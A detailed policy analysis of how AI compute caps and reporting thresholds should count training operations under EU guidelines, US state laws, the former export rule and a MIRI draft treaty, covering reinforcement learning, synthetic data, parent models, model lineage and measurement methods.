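During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a problem using only forward passes, which take about two operations per weight per token, compared with about six for updating the weights. In the example, 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and 1 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for updates on about 1.7 trillion, so the laboratory's model generates about six tokens for every one it is trained on.

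None of the texts mentions these attempts. In the EU, the case for counting them has to be inferred. The Commission's general rule is to count computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, as the attempts do. They also closely resemble private synthetic data, which providers should count under the annex. The nearest exclusion covers "purely diagnostic" work, which does not describe an attempt that shapes the next update. With the attempts included, the laboratory's European total is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, in units of 10^24, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Without them it is 9 × 10^24, and the laboratory has nothing to notify.

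The state laws are a little clearer, because "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally means all of it. Under the export rule, a developer could reach the same result in two ways. First, producing attempts is one of the "steps" of training. Second, a model that produces attempts is generating unpublished data for its own training, and the note on generated data treats different versions of a model as the same model. That note applies only once such data account for more than 10% of training operations. In the example, the updates from reinforcement learning are above that threshold, at between 11% and 14%, depending on whether the total already includes the attempts.

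The MIRI draft mentions self-play, which suggests that attempts count, since self-play consists largely of a model playing games against itself. Counting attempts could make a run illegal. If the run in the example were a tenth of the size, its updates would take exactly 10^23 FLOP, the most that the draft allows for post-training. Including the attempts would bring the total for reinforcement learning to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues meant this limit for older models, but the text of Article IV covers any post-training run.

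A treaty should explicitly count the computation a model uses to make attempts during reinforcement learning. A definition limited to weight updates would be precise, but it would omit two-thirds of this laboratory's reinforcement learning computation, and the model could not have learned what it did without that computation.

### Synthetic data

Under the Commission's rule for private synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. But the annex excludes failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. A batch that would count in full if the developer kept one sample may therefore not count at all if it keeps none. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what went into the model, but a regulator would need the developer's records to know whether it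 kept any samples from a batch.

The EU exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. A developer that collects text from the web will inevitably take in some that other models wrote, and it cannot find out how much compute those models used. Casper and colleagues also favour exempting openly available resources. However, a developer could exploit the exemption by publishing its own data.

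Under the export rule, generated data matter only if they were unpublished, came from a single model and account for more than 10% of the operations. The developer must then add the compute that model used to generate the data and, if its weights are unpublished, the compute used to train it. If several unpublished models supplied the data, only the one with the most training compute counts.

The 10% test saves developers from tracing small quantities of data, but it makes the total jump once the share passes 10%. Suppose the parent in the example generated the laboratory's private synthetic data and its weights are unpublished. If training on those data took 9% of the operations, the total would be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for pre-training and reinforcement learning. At 11%, the laboratory would have to add 2 × 10^24 for generating the data and 3 × 10^25 for training the parent, for a total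 of 4.1 × 10^25. The threshold falls at about 1.5 trillion of the 10 trillion pre-training tokens. A developer just past it would have more forms to fill in under a reporting rule, but under a cap, a few extra files of training data could make the whole run illegal.

The test ignores discarded samples, because it measures only the data on which the model trains and not how much the parent model wrote. Suppose the parent has 300 billion weights. At two operations per weight per token, 2 × 10^24 FLOP would produce about 3.3 trillion tokens. A laboratory that trained on all of them would be well over the 10% line. One that kept only the best 40% would be under it, even though it used just as much compute and probably ended up with better data.

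The export rule favoured publication more than a cap could. It exempted all published weights. It also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the best published methods would need to match the most advanced published model, so each stronger open release could raise the effective threshold for everyone else. That was reasonable for export controls, since there is little point in guarding weights weaker than those anyone can download. But if a treaty adopted the exemption, the cap would depend on the best open model released before the agreement, and several such models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

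In the MIRI draft, generating data is probably not a training run, because it changes no parameters. Scher and colleagues instead list data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", and a run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors see all of the training data before such a run, and could use it to check a count of the compute used to generate synthetic text. If they know the size of the model that wrote a text, they can calculate a minimum for that compute at two operations per weight per token. They could not see the discarded samples, so to count those they would need logs from the computers that ran the generating model.

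Those logs would be hard to interpret. MIRI's plan for monitoring chips begins by distinguishing inference from training, and generating synthetic data with a model is inference. From outside, chips used for this might look much like chips used to answer customers' questions. Counting the computation behind synthetic data under a treaty would require tracing the data from the chips that generated it to the training run that used it.

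### Reward models, failed experiments and evaluations

The Commission excludes the training of reward models and other auxiliary models, such as value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going. It gives no reason, and the exclusion fits badly with its general rule, because a reward model helps make the main model more capable. Perhaps the Commission thought the amounts too small to matter. In the example, counting the reward models would raise the European total from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.15 × 10^25.

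The exclusion's wording also causes trouble, because it applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". Some developers have a model judge its own answers, so training it as a judge changes the weights of the model that the threshold covers. Under the general rule, compute that directly contributes to updating those weights should count, but under the exclusion it need not. The annex uses the same phrase for parent models. Read literally, this absurdly makes a model that learns from its own earlier outputs its own parent, so the developer could leave out its pre-training. The Commission surely did not intend this, and a treaty could avoid the problem by stating that anything that updates the model's own weights always counts.

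The Commission does give a reason for excluding failed experiments. Compute need not count if it improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". A researcher who uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to find out that an idea does not work has learned something, but none of that computation goes into the model. The exclusion also covers successful research that leads to more efficient training techniques. Without it, developers would have to decide which past projects had helped with which model, and two honest developers could give very different answers.

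The reason depends on a person learning from the experiment and applying the lesson to the model. Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose for a run, such as how far each update moves the weights. If software tries a thousand combinations and passes the best one to the main run, it is doubtful that any person has learnt a lesson. Scher and colleagues' definition of training includes large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters. AI agents that design and run experiments raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. As people do less of this work, the Commission's exclusion should cover less computation, if officials apply it as written.

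Evaluations are the easiest category. Testing a finished model requires forward passes and leaves its weights unchanged. The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as long as they are purely diagnostic. The MIRI definition also excludes them because nothing is optimised. The draft still allows special permission for safety evaluations, presumably because some involve training. For example, testers may fine-tune a model on dangerous material to find out what a malicious user could turn the model into.

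### The parent model

The parent model's training compute, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is the largest item in the example, and lawmakers have treated parent models' compute in very different ways. A small model that learns from a larger one's outputs can become more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Leaving out the parent's compute therefore understates what went into the child, but counting it may require the developer of a tiny model to report an enormous figure. It also means that the compute of a parent with a hundred children will be counted in a hundred totals.

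Casper and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models, another name for parents, but the final annex of July 2025 excludes the compute used to train them and gives no reason. The forward passes a parent uses to generate private training data still count toward the child's total, so the laboratory in the example must count the 2 × 10^24 FLOP used to run the parent but can leave out the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it.

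New York first took a different approach, which it later abandoned. Under the original RAISE Act, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes it, a model was a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one, even if its own training fell below those thresholds, provided its compute cost more than $5 million. That minimum spared students and hobbyists. Because the distilled model's legal status came from the original model's, no one had to add together the operations used to train the two.

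The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026, passed its second chamber on 11 March and was signed by Hochul on 27 March. It removed the distillation clause. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was objecting to the bill in general and does not seem to have given a particular reason for dropping distillation. The simplest explanation is that lawmakers adopted California's definition, which has no such clause.

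Removing the clause that covered distillation weakens the argument that distillation is one of the "other material modifications" that count under the amended law. That argument was never strong, because a distilled model trained from scratch is a new model and not a modification of its parent. A developer who starts from the parent's own weights, for instance by removing some of them and retraining the rest, probably does have to count the parent's training.

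The export rule contained the most careful compromise. It counted the parent's training compute only if the parent's weights were unpublished and its data passed the 10% test, and it counted each operation only once. In the rule's example, model A helps to train models B and C, which help to train D, and D's total includes A's operations once. This suggests that a developer must trace the chain back beyond the immediate parent. That would be hard for a company that bought its data from a competitor, since the competitor may not want to disclose how much compute its model took. The rule was defunct before anyone could find out how well this worked.

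Under a cap, counting the parent's compute differs from New York's inherited status only when the parent is below the cap. If the parent took more compute than the cap allows, adding its operations puts every child over the limit, however small the child is. Both rules then amount to a ban on distilling from large models.

Nearly all the large parent models would predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Their draft limits further training of such a model to 10^23 FLOP, but training a new model on the old one's outputs (distillation) apparently counts as pre-training, which has a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Unless the list of approved methods excludes distillation, a developer could use ten times as much compute to distill an old model into a new one as to improve the old one.

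### Whether safety work should be exempt

Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only for safety because accounting rules should not discourage developers from reducing risk. For example, a developer whose model has reached 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP under the European count might want to use another 0.4 × 10^24 to train it to refuse dangerous requests. That training would take the model over 10^25 and trigger the systemic-risk duties, so a developer who wanted to avoid those duties would have a reason to release the less safe version.

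A cap strengthens this incentive. If a developer may use only 10^24 FLOP, every operation it uses for safety leaves one fewer for making the model more useful. Competing developers would be tempted to use the whole allowance for usefulness.

Safety work is hard to define. The Commission exempts safety testing but not safety training, because it counts any computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. That rule is easy to apply, but it leaves the developer in the example with the same bad incentive. A wider exemption would depend on the developer's purpose, which is often mixed. Training a model to follow its users' intentions makes it less likely to do harm and also a better product. Researchers originally developed reinforcement learning from human feedback largely to align models with what people want, and it became a standard step in making commercial chatbots.

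A generous exemption for safety training would do little harm in a disclosure law, because a developer who abused it would only avoid some paperwork for a while. If a cap had the same exemption, the developer could train a stronger model than the treaty allows, and an inspector would have to judge from code and data whether the extra training was really for safety. The parties could limit the damage with a fixed allowance, such as up to 5% on top of the cap for safety training that inspectors have approved in advance. A developer who misused all of it would exceed the cap by only 5%, far less than the differences between the counting rules discussed above.

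### What a treaty could leave out

The exclusion for evaluations could go into a treaty almost unchanged. Inspectors can check it by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights taken before and after the test, without asking about anyone's purpose. The treaty should also bar the developer from later training on what the model wrote during the test, since those outputs would then be synthetic data. Tests that involve training would need permission, as they do under the MIRI draft.

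The count should also exclude computation used to generate public data, because developers could not trace the origin of everything on the internet. Limiting the exclusion to data that was public before the parties signed would prevent a developer from exempting its own new data by publishing it. This cut-off date would become a burden as more of the web became newer than the treaty, so the technical body would need to approve later collections from time to time.

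Failed experiments are a harder case. Leaving them out of a model's total is sensible for the reason the Commission gives, but the treaty still has to cover them, because an experiment can itself produce a dangerous model. The MIRI draft takes the better approach of treating each experiment as a training run with its own limit. The 4 × 10^24 FLOP in the example might be forty experiments of 10^23 FLOP each, all lawful with approval, or a single failed run at four times the cap. An automated search whose result goes straight into the main run should count towards that run.

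A treaty has little reason to adopt the Commission's exclusion of compute used for reward models. Developers know how much they use, the amount is usually modest, and the Commission has given no argument for leaving it out.

Parent models need a separate rule. A ban on distilling from models above the cap would be simpler than adding up the compute of several generations, and developers would need to know only whether a competitor's model was over the limit, not how much compute it took. The technical body could keep a list of such models. The ban should apply only to deliberate use above a minimum share of the training data, like the 10% in the export rule, so that a developer does not break the treaty by collecting web pages that an old chatbot wrote. The parties would probably want the share to be well below 10%, because crossing it would make a run illegal. Inspectors would also need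 a reliable way to recognise a model's writing or to check where the developer got it.

Whatever computation the parties decide to count, they should choose the cap and the counting rule together. Scher and colleagues compare their cap with Epoch AI's estimates of the compute behind existing models, which mostly cover the training runs and not the experiments and synthetic data around them. If a treaty kept the cap at 10^24 FLOP but adopted the European count, it would forbid some models that appear to be under the cap in that comparison. If the example is scaled down to a tenth of its size, pre-training and weight updates come to 70% of the cap, and adding the attempts and synthetic data brings the total to 110%.

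## When do separate training runs count as one?

Once a treaty has settled which operations count, it must also specify which of them to add together. During training, developers regularly save the model's weights to a file, called a checkpoint, in case a machine fails. Anyone with the file can resume training from it an hour later, or a year later in another country. The finished weights contain no record of where training stopped, so whoever operates the chips decides where one run ends and the next begins.

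A developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, stop, and start a new run of the same size from the saved weights. If the cap applies to each run, both runs are lawful. If it applies to the model, the total of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP is over the limit, but the parties then have to define when a changed model becomes a different model. The cap could also apply to a model's lineage, meaning all the earlier models whose weights went into the present one, whoever trained them.

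### The European lifecycle

The European Commission counts training compute by model and interprets "model" broadly, because techniques such as merging make it hard to tell where one model ends. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes all later work on the model by the provider, or by others on its behalf, before or after release. If a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning a year after release, the Commission counts 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for a single model, and the provider must notify it.

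The European Commission's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), proposes that a provider's own modification could produce a distinct model if it used more compute than a third of the relevant threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, notes that in the final text a provider's later work never creates a new model. A cap should follow the final text, because if a large enough update made a new model, the developer could argue for restarting the compute count at zero.

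The guidelines also require a provider that merges or averages existing models, or starts a new model from old weights, to include the original training compute. This rule matters because merging takes almost no computation. Averaging two models of 100 billion weights each needs a few hundred billion operations, which a laptop can do in minutes, so a limit on the compute of each run would never apply to it.

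Suppose ten teams start from the same checkpoint, which took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Each trains it on different data with another 10^23, and they average the resulting models. No team's model took more than 10^24 FLOP, including the checkpoint, but the merged model took 1.9 × 10^24. Adding the ten models' totals would give 10^25, because it would count the shared checkpoint ten times. The guidelines do not cover shared checkpoints. A treaty could follow the defunct American export rule, which counted each operation only once.

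### When somebody else modifies the model

The European count changes when a different company modifies the model. In the Commission's view, that company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which would be more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

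If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, it should use a third of the threshold for that model's class. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Since most models in a class are well above its threshold, this fallback is usually stricter than a third of the original model's actual compute. In the example, it would lower the cutoff from 2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which gives the modifier a good reason to find out the actual figure.

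The European Commission chose a relative test because the compute needed for a modification depends on the size of the model. Training on 100 billion extra tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 10 billion weights and 6 × 10^22 for one with 100 billion. A fixed threshold between those figures would cover the second modification but not the first, although both developers did the same thing with the same data. The Commission also set its threshold high deliberately. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive burdens.

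Rules that treat modification as a small addition to someone else's model already look dated. In July 2025 the European Commission thought that few modifications would use even a third as much compute as the original model. Eight months later Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from that base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the Commission's one-third threshold. For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%, or nearly six times the original compute.

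The Commission's draft had a further test that would have been useful for a cap. It applied when the original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the amount. If the original training compute and the compute used for the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the modifier took on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's risks.

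The section on modifiers in the final guidelines omits this test. If an original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modification took 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modifier does not become a provider because the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original. A modification of 4 × 10^24 would make the modifier a provider, and under the rule on reused weights it would presumably have to report the full 1.3 × 10^25. The final guidelines therefore still add up compute from different companies, but only after one of them has made a large enough modification.

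A treaty should not copy the relative test. The test is fair to large and small models in a law that requires documentation, but under a cap it would give the most capable models the largest allowance. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, one third is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or thirty-three times the whole cap in the MIRI draft agreement. That draft sets a fixed post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, which is proportionally stricter for larger models, as a cap meant to limit capabilities should be.

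### The gap in California's wording

In defining a frontier model, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the compute used in the original training run and in later "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", such as fine-tuning. This is clear enough if one company does everything. If another company trained the base model, it is unclear whether the count includes that company's run or only the modifier's own work.

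The definition of a frontier developer supports the narrower result. It covers a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25. The model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but neither company has used that much. A single company that did all the training would be a frontier developer, but if two companies divide it, California's definition may cover neither.

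*More on SB 53*, a critical commentary written before the bill passed, also concludes that a company has no duties under the bill if it fine-tunes someone else's model. A reader replied that the wording on what to count seems to include the original run. Both readings are possible because the bill uses one provision to measure the model and another to identify the person. The phrase "the person has used" makes the commentary's reading more likely, though a court could disagree. New York copied the provision on what to count, so the same uncertainty probably exists there.

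An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt explicitly with modifications. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes that June's version, under which a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. With less compute, the result would have been only a "derivative", for which the original developer kept some duties. A new state office could have changed the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. The committee's analysis does not mention adding successive modifications together, so two companies could apparently have used 2 × 10^25 operations each, one after the other, without either reaching the threshold.

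### "Any training run" in the MIRI draft

A cap that does not say when separate training runs count as one would let developers train models that the parties meant to forbid. Article IV of the MIRI draft bans "any training run" above 10^24 FLOP and "any post-training run" above 10^23. The draft's definitions also refer to single runs, with pre-training as "the training run" that first optimises a model's parameters on large-scale data and post-training as "a training run" that comes afterwards. The articles do not specify when one run ends and another starts, and they do not clearly state that the compute used in successive runs is added together.

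Scher and colleagues probably meant separate runs used to train the same AI to count together. Their summary applies the limits to "total training FLOP", and their notes on the definitions refer to the total operations used to train an AI. They also tried to prevent other kinds of evasion. Article V forbids parties from breaking up chip clusters to avoid declaring them, and Article VIII restricts research into training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds. But neither article forbids a developer from dividing one long training run into several short ones by ordinary methods. A government accused of a violation would cite the articles, which are binding, rather than the notes.

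On a literal reading of the treaty, a developer could pre-train a model with 10^24 FLOP and then double the total with ten post-training runs of 10^23. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each of these post-training runs in writing, and they would probably refuse once they noticed the pattern. However, runs below 10^22 need no approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone may keep outside monitored facilities, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22. Eleven runs of just under that size would take less than twelve weeks, and together they would exceed the post-training limit of 10^23 without breaking the treaty.

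The draft is better on models that predate the agreement. Any training of such a model counts as post-training, even if the developer only continues the original pre-training on fresh text. Without this clause, a developer could resume an old run and claim the full allowance of 10^24. But the 10^23 limit on post-training is meant to prevent large modifications of these models, and it can't do that if a developer can use the full amount repeatedly.

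### One chain under three rules

Suppose a laboratory pre-trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. Five developers then modify it in turn, each starting from the previous developer's result and using 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute behind the final model is 10^24 + 5 × (3 × 10^23) = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

None of the five becomes a provider under the European test, because each has used 30% of the original compute, which is below the threshold of one third. But "original" may not mean the laboratory's model. If it means the version each developer received, the shares fall from 30% for the first to about 14% for the fifth, and the amount each developer may use without becoming a provider grows along the chain. The total could then rise by almost a third at every step. Eight developers could bring it from 10^24 to nearly 10^25, and a ninth could take it past the systemic-risk threshold,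 without any of them becoming a provider.

The next table applies a single cap of 10^24 to the chain of five in three ways.

| Unit | Figures to compare with the cap | Result | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run | 10^24, then 3 × 10^23 five times | All lawful | A log of each run |
| Each actor's work on the model | 10^24, then 3 × 10^23 five times | All lawful | All of a developer's runs on the model, and who controls the developer |
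| The lineage | 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 × 10^24 | The first modification breaks the cap | The total behind the starting weights, passed on with every copy |

MIRI's separate limit on post-training improves the per-run rule because it would catch all five modifications, each of which exceeds 10^23 FLOP. But the developers could still lawfully reach the same total with fifteen runs of 10^23 FLOP each.

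Counting by actor stops one company from doing this alone. If the laboratory had made all five modifications itself, its total of 2.5 × 10^24 operations would have broken the cap. But the rule gives that laboratory a reason to bring in partners, and governments have the most potential partners. A state that wanted a stronger model than the treaty allows could have five of its research institutes take turns training it, each staying within its own limit. Inspectors would then have to prove that the institutes were acting together, which is much harder than adding up operations.

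The lineage rule gives the same result however many institutes take part, but it overstates the danger of some chains. If the five developers trained the model for tax law, Portuguese, chemistry, customer service and poetry, it would probably be much weaker than a model from one well-planned run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and some of the later training might undo the earlier. But a coordinated group would choose training that builds on what came before, and a cap has to constrain such a group. Lineage is therefore the right unit for a cap if the parties can keep the necessary records and allow for minor changes.

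### Keeping track of open weights

Records of a model's total training compute are easiest to keep when the weights never leave the company that made them. Many customers fine-tune a model through the provider's online service without receiving a copy. The European Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and whoever has that control can also keep a running total of the compute used.

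People can download an open-weight model, train it further and publish the result under a new name, and *More on SB 53* points out that some of these people are anonymous. Even well-known companies do not always name the base model. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 only after users found references to Kimi and asked about them. Cursor had no obvious legal reason to hide this, since Moonshot's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), describes an authorised commercial partnership. Under a cap, a developer whose base model had used up most of the limit would have a strong reason to lie about it.

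A treaty could address this with a public register of weights. Each entry would hold a digital fingerprint of the file, the total compute used to produce it and the entries it descends from. Inspectors would approve a run above 10^22 FLOP only if it started from random weights or from a registered file, and they would register the result. The MIRI draft already gives inspectors most of the access they need, because they see the code and data before such a run and can demand checkpoints during it. The draft would also have to let them see the starting weights. A company that relied on an entry in good faith should not be liable if the entry turned out to be wrong.

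Fingerprints alone would not be enough, since changing a single weight produces a new one. Inspectors would also have to compare the weights, which usually stay close to those of the base model after light training. This comparison becomes less reliable with more training. If nobody can trace a file's history, the parties could borrow the principle behind the European fallback and apply a stricter limit. The simplest version would be to refuse approval and tell the developer to start again from a registered ancestor.

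Runs below 10^22 FLOP would still go largely undetected. A lineage rule would make the eleven small runs on a private cluster illegal, but it would not help detect them. Only the limit on unmonitored chips keeps that problem small, because reaching a large compute total on so few chips takes a long time.

The register would follow each line of descent separately. Thousands of people may fine-tune the same open model, but their compute would be added together only if somebody merged the results. Similarly, the compute Cursor spent on Composer 2 belongs in Composer 2.5's total only if Cursor continued from Composer 2's weights rather than starting afresh from Kimi K2.5. Distillation passes on no weights, so even a perfect register would not cover it.

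### Leaving room for harmless changes

The obvious objection to counting by lineage is that it would prevent useful models from being updated. Once a model had reached 10^24 FLOP, any further training would be illegal. A hospital could not use 10^19 FLOP to adapt the model to its own records, although that would add only a thousandth of one percent to the total. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw could not fix it with more training. Models already above 10^24 FLOP before the agreement could never be trained further. The treaty would then make people less safe, because they would keep using old models with known faults.

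This is a serious objection to a bare total, but an allowance for adaptation would answer most of it. The parties could keep MIRI's figure of 10^23 FLOP and make it cumulative, so that all later training along one line of descent could add at most that much beyond the cap. For a model trained before the agreement, the allowance would cover all training after the agreement enters into force, whatever the model's original total. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so the allowance would fit more than 16,000 of these modifications one after another. In the chain of five, the first modification alone would be three times the allowance.

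A long chain could still use up its allowance, and the last developer could not then make even a small correction. That developer could go back to an earlier version with more allowance left and repeat only the changes it needed. This would waste some work, but the original base would always be available with its full allowance of 10^23, at least if its weights were public.

Developers could no longer heavily modify a model already at the cap. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor continued pre-training an open model on a large body of code and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated programming tasks. This produced a better programming tool, and a company that wanted to do the same for medicine or engineering would need an exception. Supporters of a cap have to accept that loss, because the same method can also turn an old public model into one the treaty was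 written to prevent.

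## How should operations be measured, and how much error can a limit bear?

A running total along a model's lineage is only as accurate as the figures developers enter, and two careful people can give very different figures for the same run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion weights on 8.5 trillion tokens, using 1,000 H100 chips for 20 days. Depending on the method, estimates of the compute used range from 5.1 × 10^23 to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or from about half the cap in the MIRI draft agreement to more than three times that cap. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) noted that there was no standard way to measure training compute. A year later, the European Commission described two methods in its guidelines but left providers free to use others.

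### Counting chips and counting weights

The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time for which they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips achieve on average.

An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 20 days are 1,728,000 seconds. If the chips in the example achieve 40% of their peak, the run uses 1,000 × 1,728,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A provider with several kinds of chip uses a weighted average for H. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

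Utilisation is the weak point in the estimate, because it depends on the software, the network and how often the run stalls. In one worked example, the European Commission takes a language model whose developer reported 370,000 H100-hours, assumes 50% utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the result would have been 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The architecture-based approach ignores the machines and multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For some large language models this reduces to

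C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model sees it. The backward pass accounts for four of the six operations because, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains, each layer has to work out both how its own weights should change and what error to hand back to the layer before it. For the example, 6 × 10^10 × 8.5 × 10^12 gives 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

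The Commission recommends this short formula only for "dense" models, in which every token passes through every weight once. Many large models don't work this way. If a model has 100 billion weights but uses only 10 billion of them for any one token, the formula gives ten times the true figure. If a model sends each token through the same layers four times, the formula gives a quarter of the true figure.

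The formula also undercounts operations for long inputs, because it leaves out most of the work of attention, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. According to the European Commission, this work is negligible if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. That condition looks like a mistake, because even toy models meet it. For an input of a million tokens, it requires only well over 83,000 parameters. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites for the formula instead compares the input's length with the width of the model's layers, which is usually in the thousands. In a model 10,000 wide, attention adds about 7% for inputs of 8,000 tokens. For inputs of a million tokens, it takes about eight times as much computation as everything the formula counts.

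### Recomputation

The example run has two correct totals, 5.1 × 10^23 and 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard and recalculate them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per weight per token to eight, a third more. Engineers therefore distinguish model FLOP, which the training mathematically requires, from hardware FLOP, which the chips perform.

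The European Commission lets providers leave out recomputed activations, which is reasonable because repeating a calculation adds nothing to the training. A provider whose chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of them repeats, can report 9.0 × 10^24 and does not have to notify the Commission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example with a wider gap, in which a data centre declares a run of 10^25 FLOP but its chips have performed 1.5 × 10^25.

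In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues define FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done" and make no exception for repeated operations. Read literally, this definition makes a run of 9 × 10^23 model FLOP with full recomputation illegal, because the chips perform 1.2 × 10^24. Counting hardware FLOP would spare inspectors from working out which operations were repeats. It would also favour countries with better chips, because a developer whose chips have little memory must recompute more and would get less training out of the same cap. A treaty could make the choice of measure matter less by capping the ratio of hardware to model operations. If the maximum were four to three, for example, inspectors who had measured one quantity could calculate a bound on the other.

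### Number formats

Chips can store numbers with more or fewer bits. The common floating-point formats, FP32, FP16 and FP8, use 32, 16 and 8 bits. Formats with fewer bits are less precise but faster to work with, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in FP16. Integer formats, such as INT8, hold only whole numbers.

The existing texts differ in how they count operations in different number formats. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the floating-point precision. California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations" and give no weights, so presumably each operation counts once. The MIRI draft uses the plain total or the FP16-equivalent total, whichever is higher.

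| Operations performed | EU | California and New York | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 in FP8 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24, because the plain total is higher |
| 10^24 in FP32 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24, if conversion follows the number of bits |
| 10^24 in INT8 | None, on a literal reading | 10^24 | Probably 10^24 |

The table includes an "if" because Scher and colleagues do not give a rate for converting between number formats. They weight operations by bit length when defining a chip's capacity, which suggests that one FP32 operation counts as two FP16 operations. A rate based on speed would vary from chip to chip, so a treaty would have to list the rates.

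MIRI's rule sensibly counts whichever is higher, the plain total of operations or their FP16 equivalent. If FP8 operations counted half, a developer could perform twice as many under the same cap. If all operations counted equally, a developer with time to spare could switch to a more precise format and get slightly more out of each one. Taking the higher figure prevents both, but the draft does not make clear whether to compare the figures for whole runs or for single operations. A run might use 6 × 10^23 operations in FP8 and 3 × 10^23 in FP32. Its plain total and FP16 equivalent are both 9 × 10^23, so it is lawful if inspectors compare whole runs. If they apply the rule to each operation, the FP8 and FP32 parts each count as 6 × 10^23, and the run is 20% over the cap of 10^24.

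Integer arithmetic matters little today. *Training Compute Thresholds* observed in 2024 that most training used floating-point operations, but that this could change. A ban limited to floating-point operations would encourage developers to switch to integers. The American wording avoids this by covering integer operations too, but taken literally it also includes the integer arithmetic that every chip uses to keep track of memory addresses, which published estimates leave out. A treaty should count only the operations, in any number format, that process the model's weights, activations and gradients (the calculated changes to the weights).

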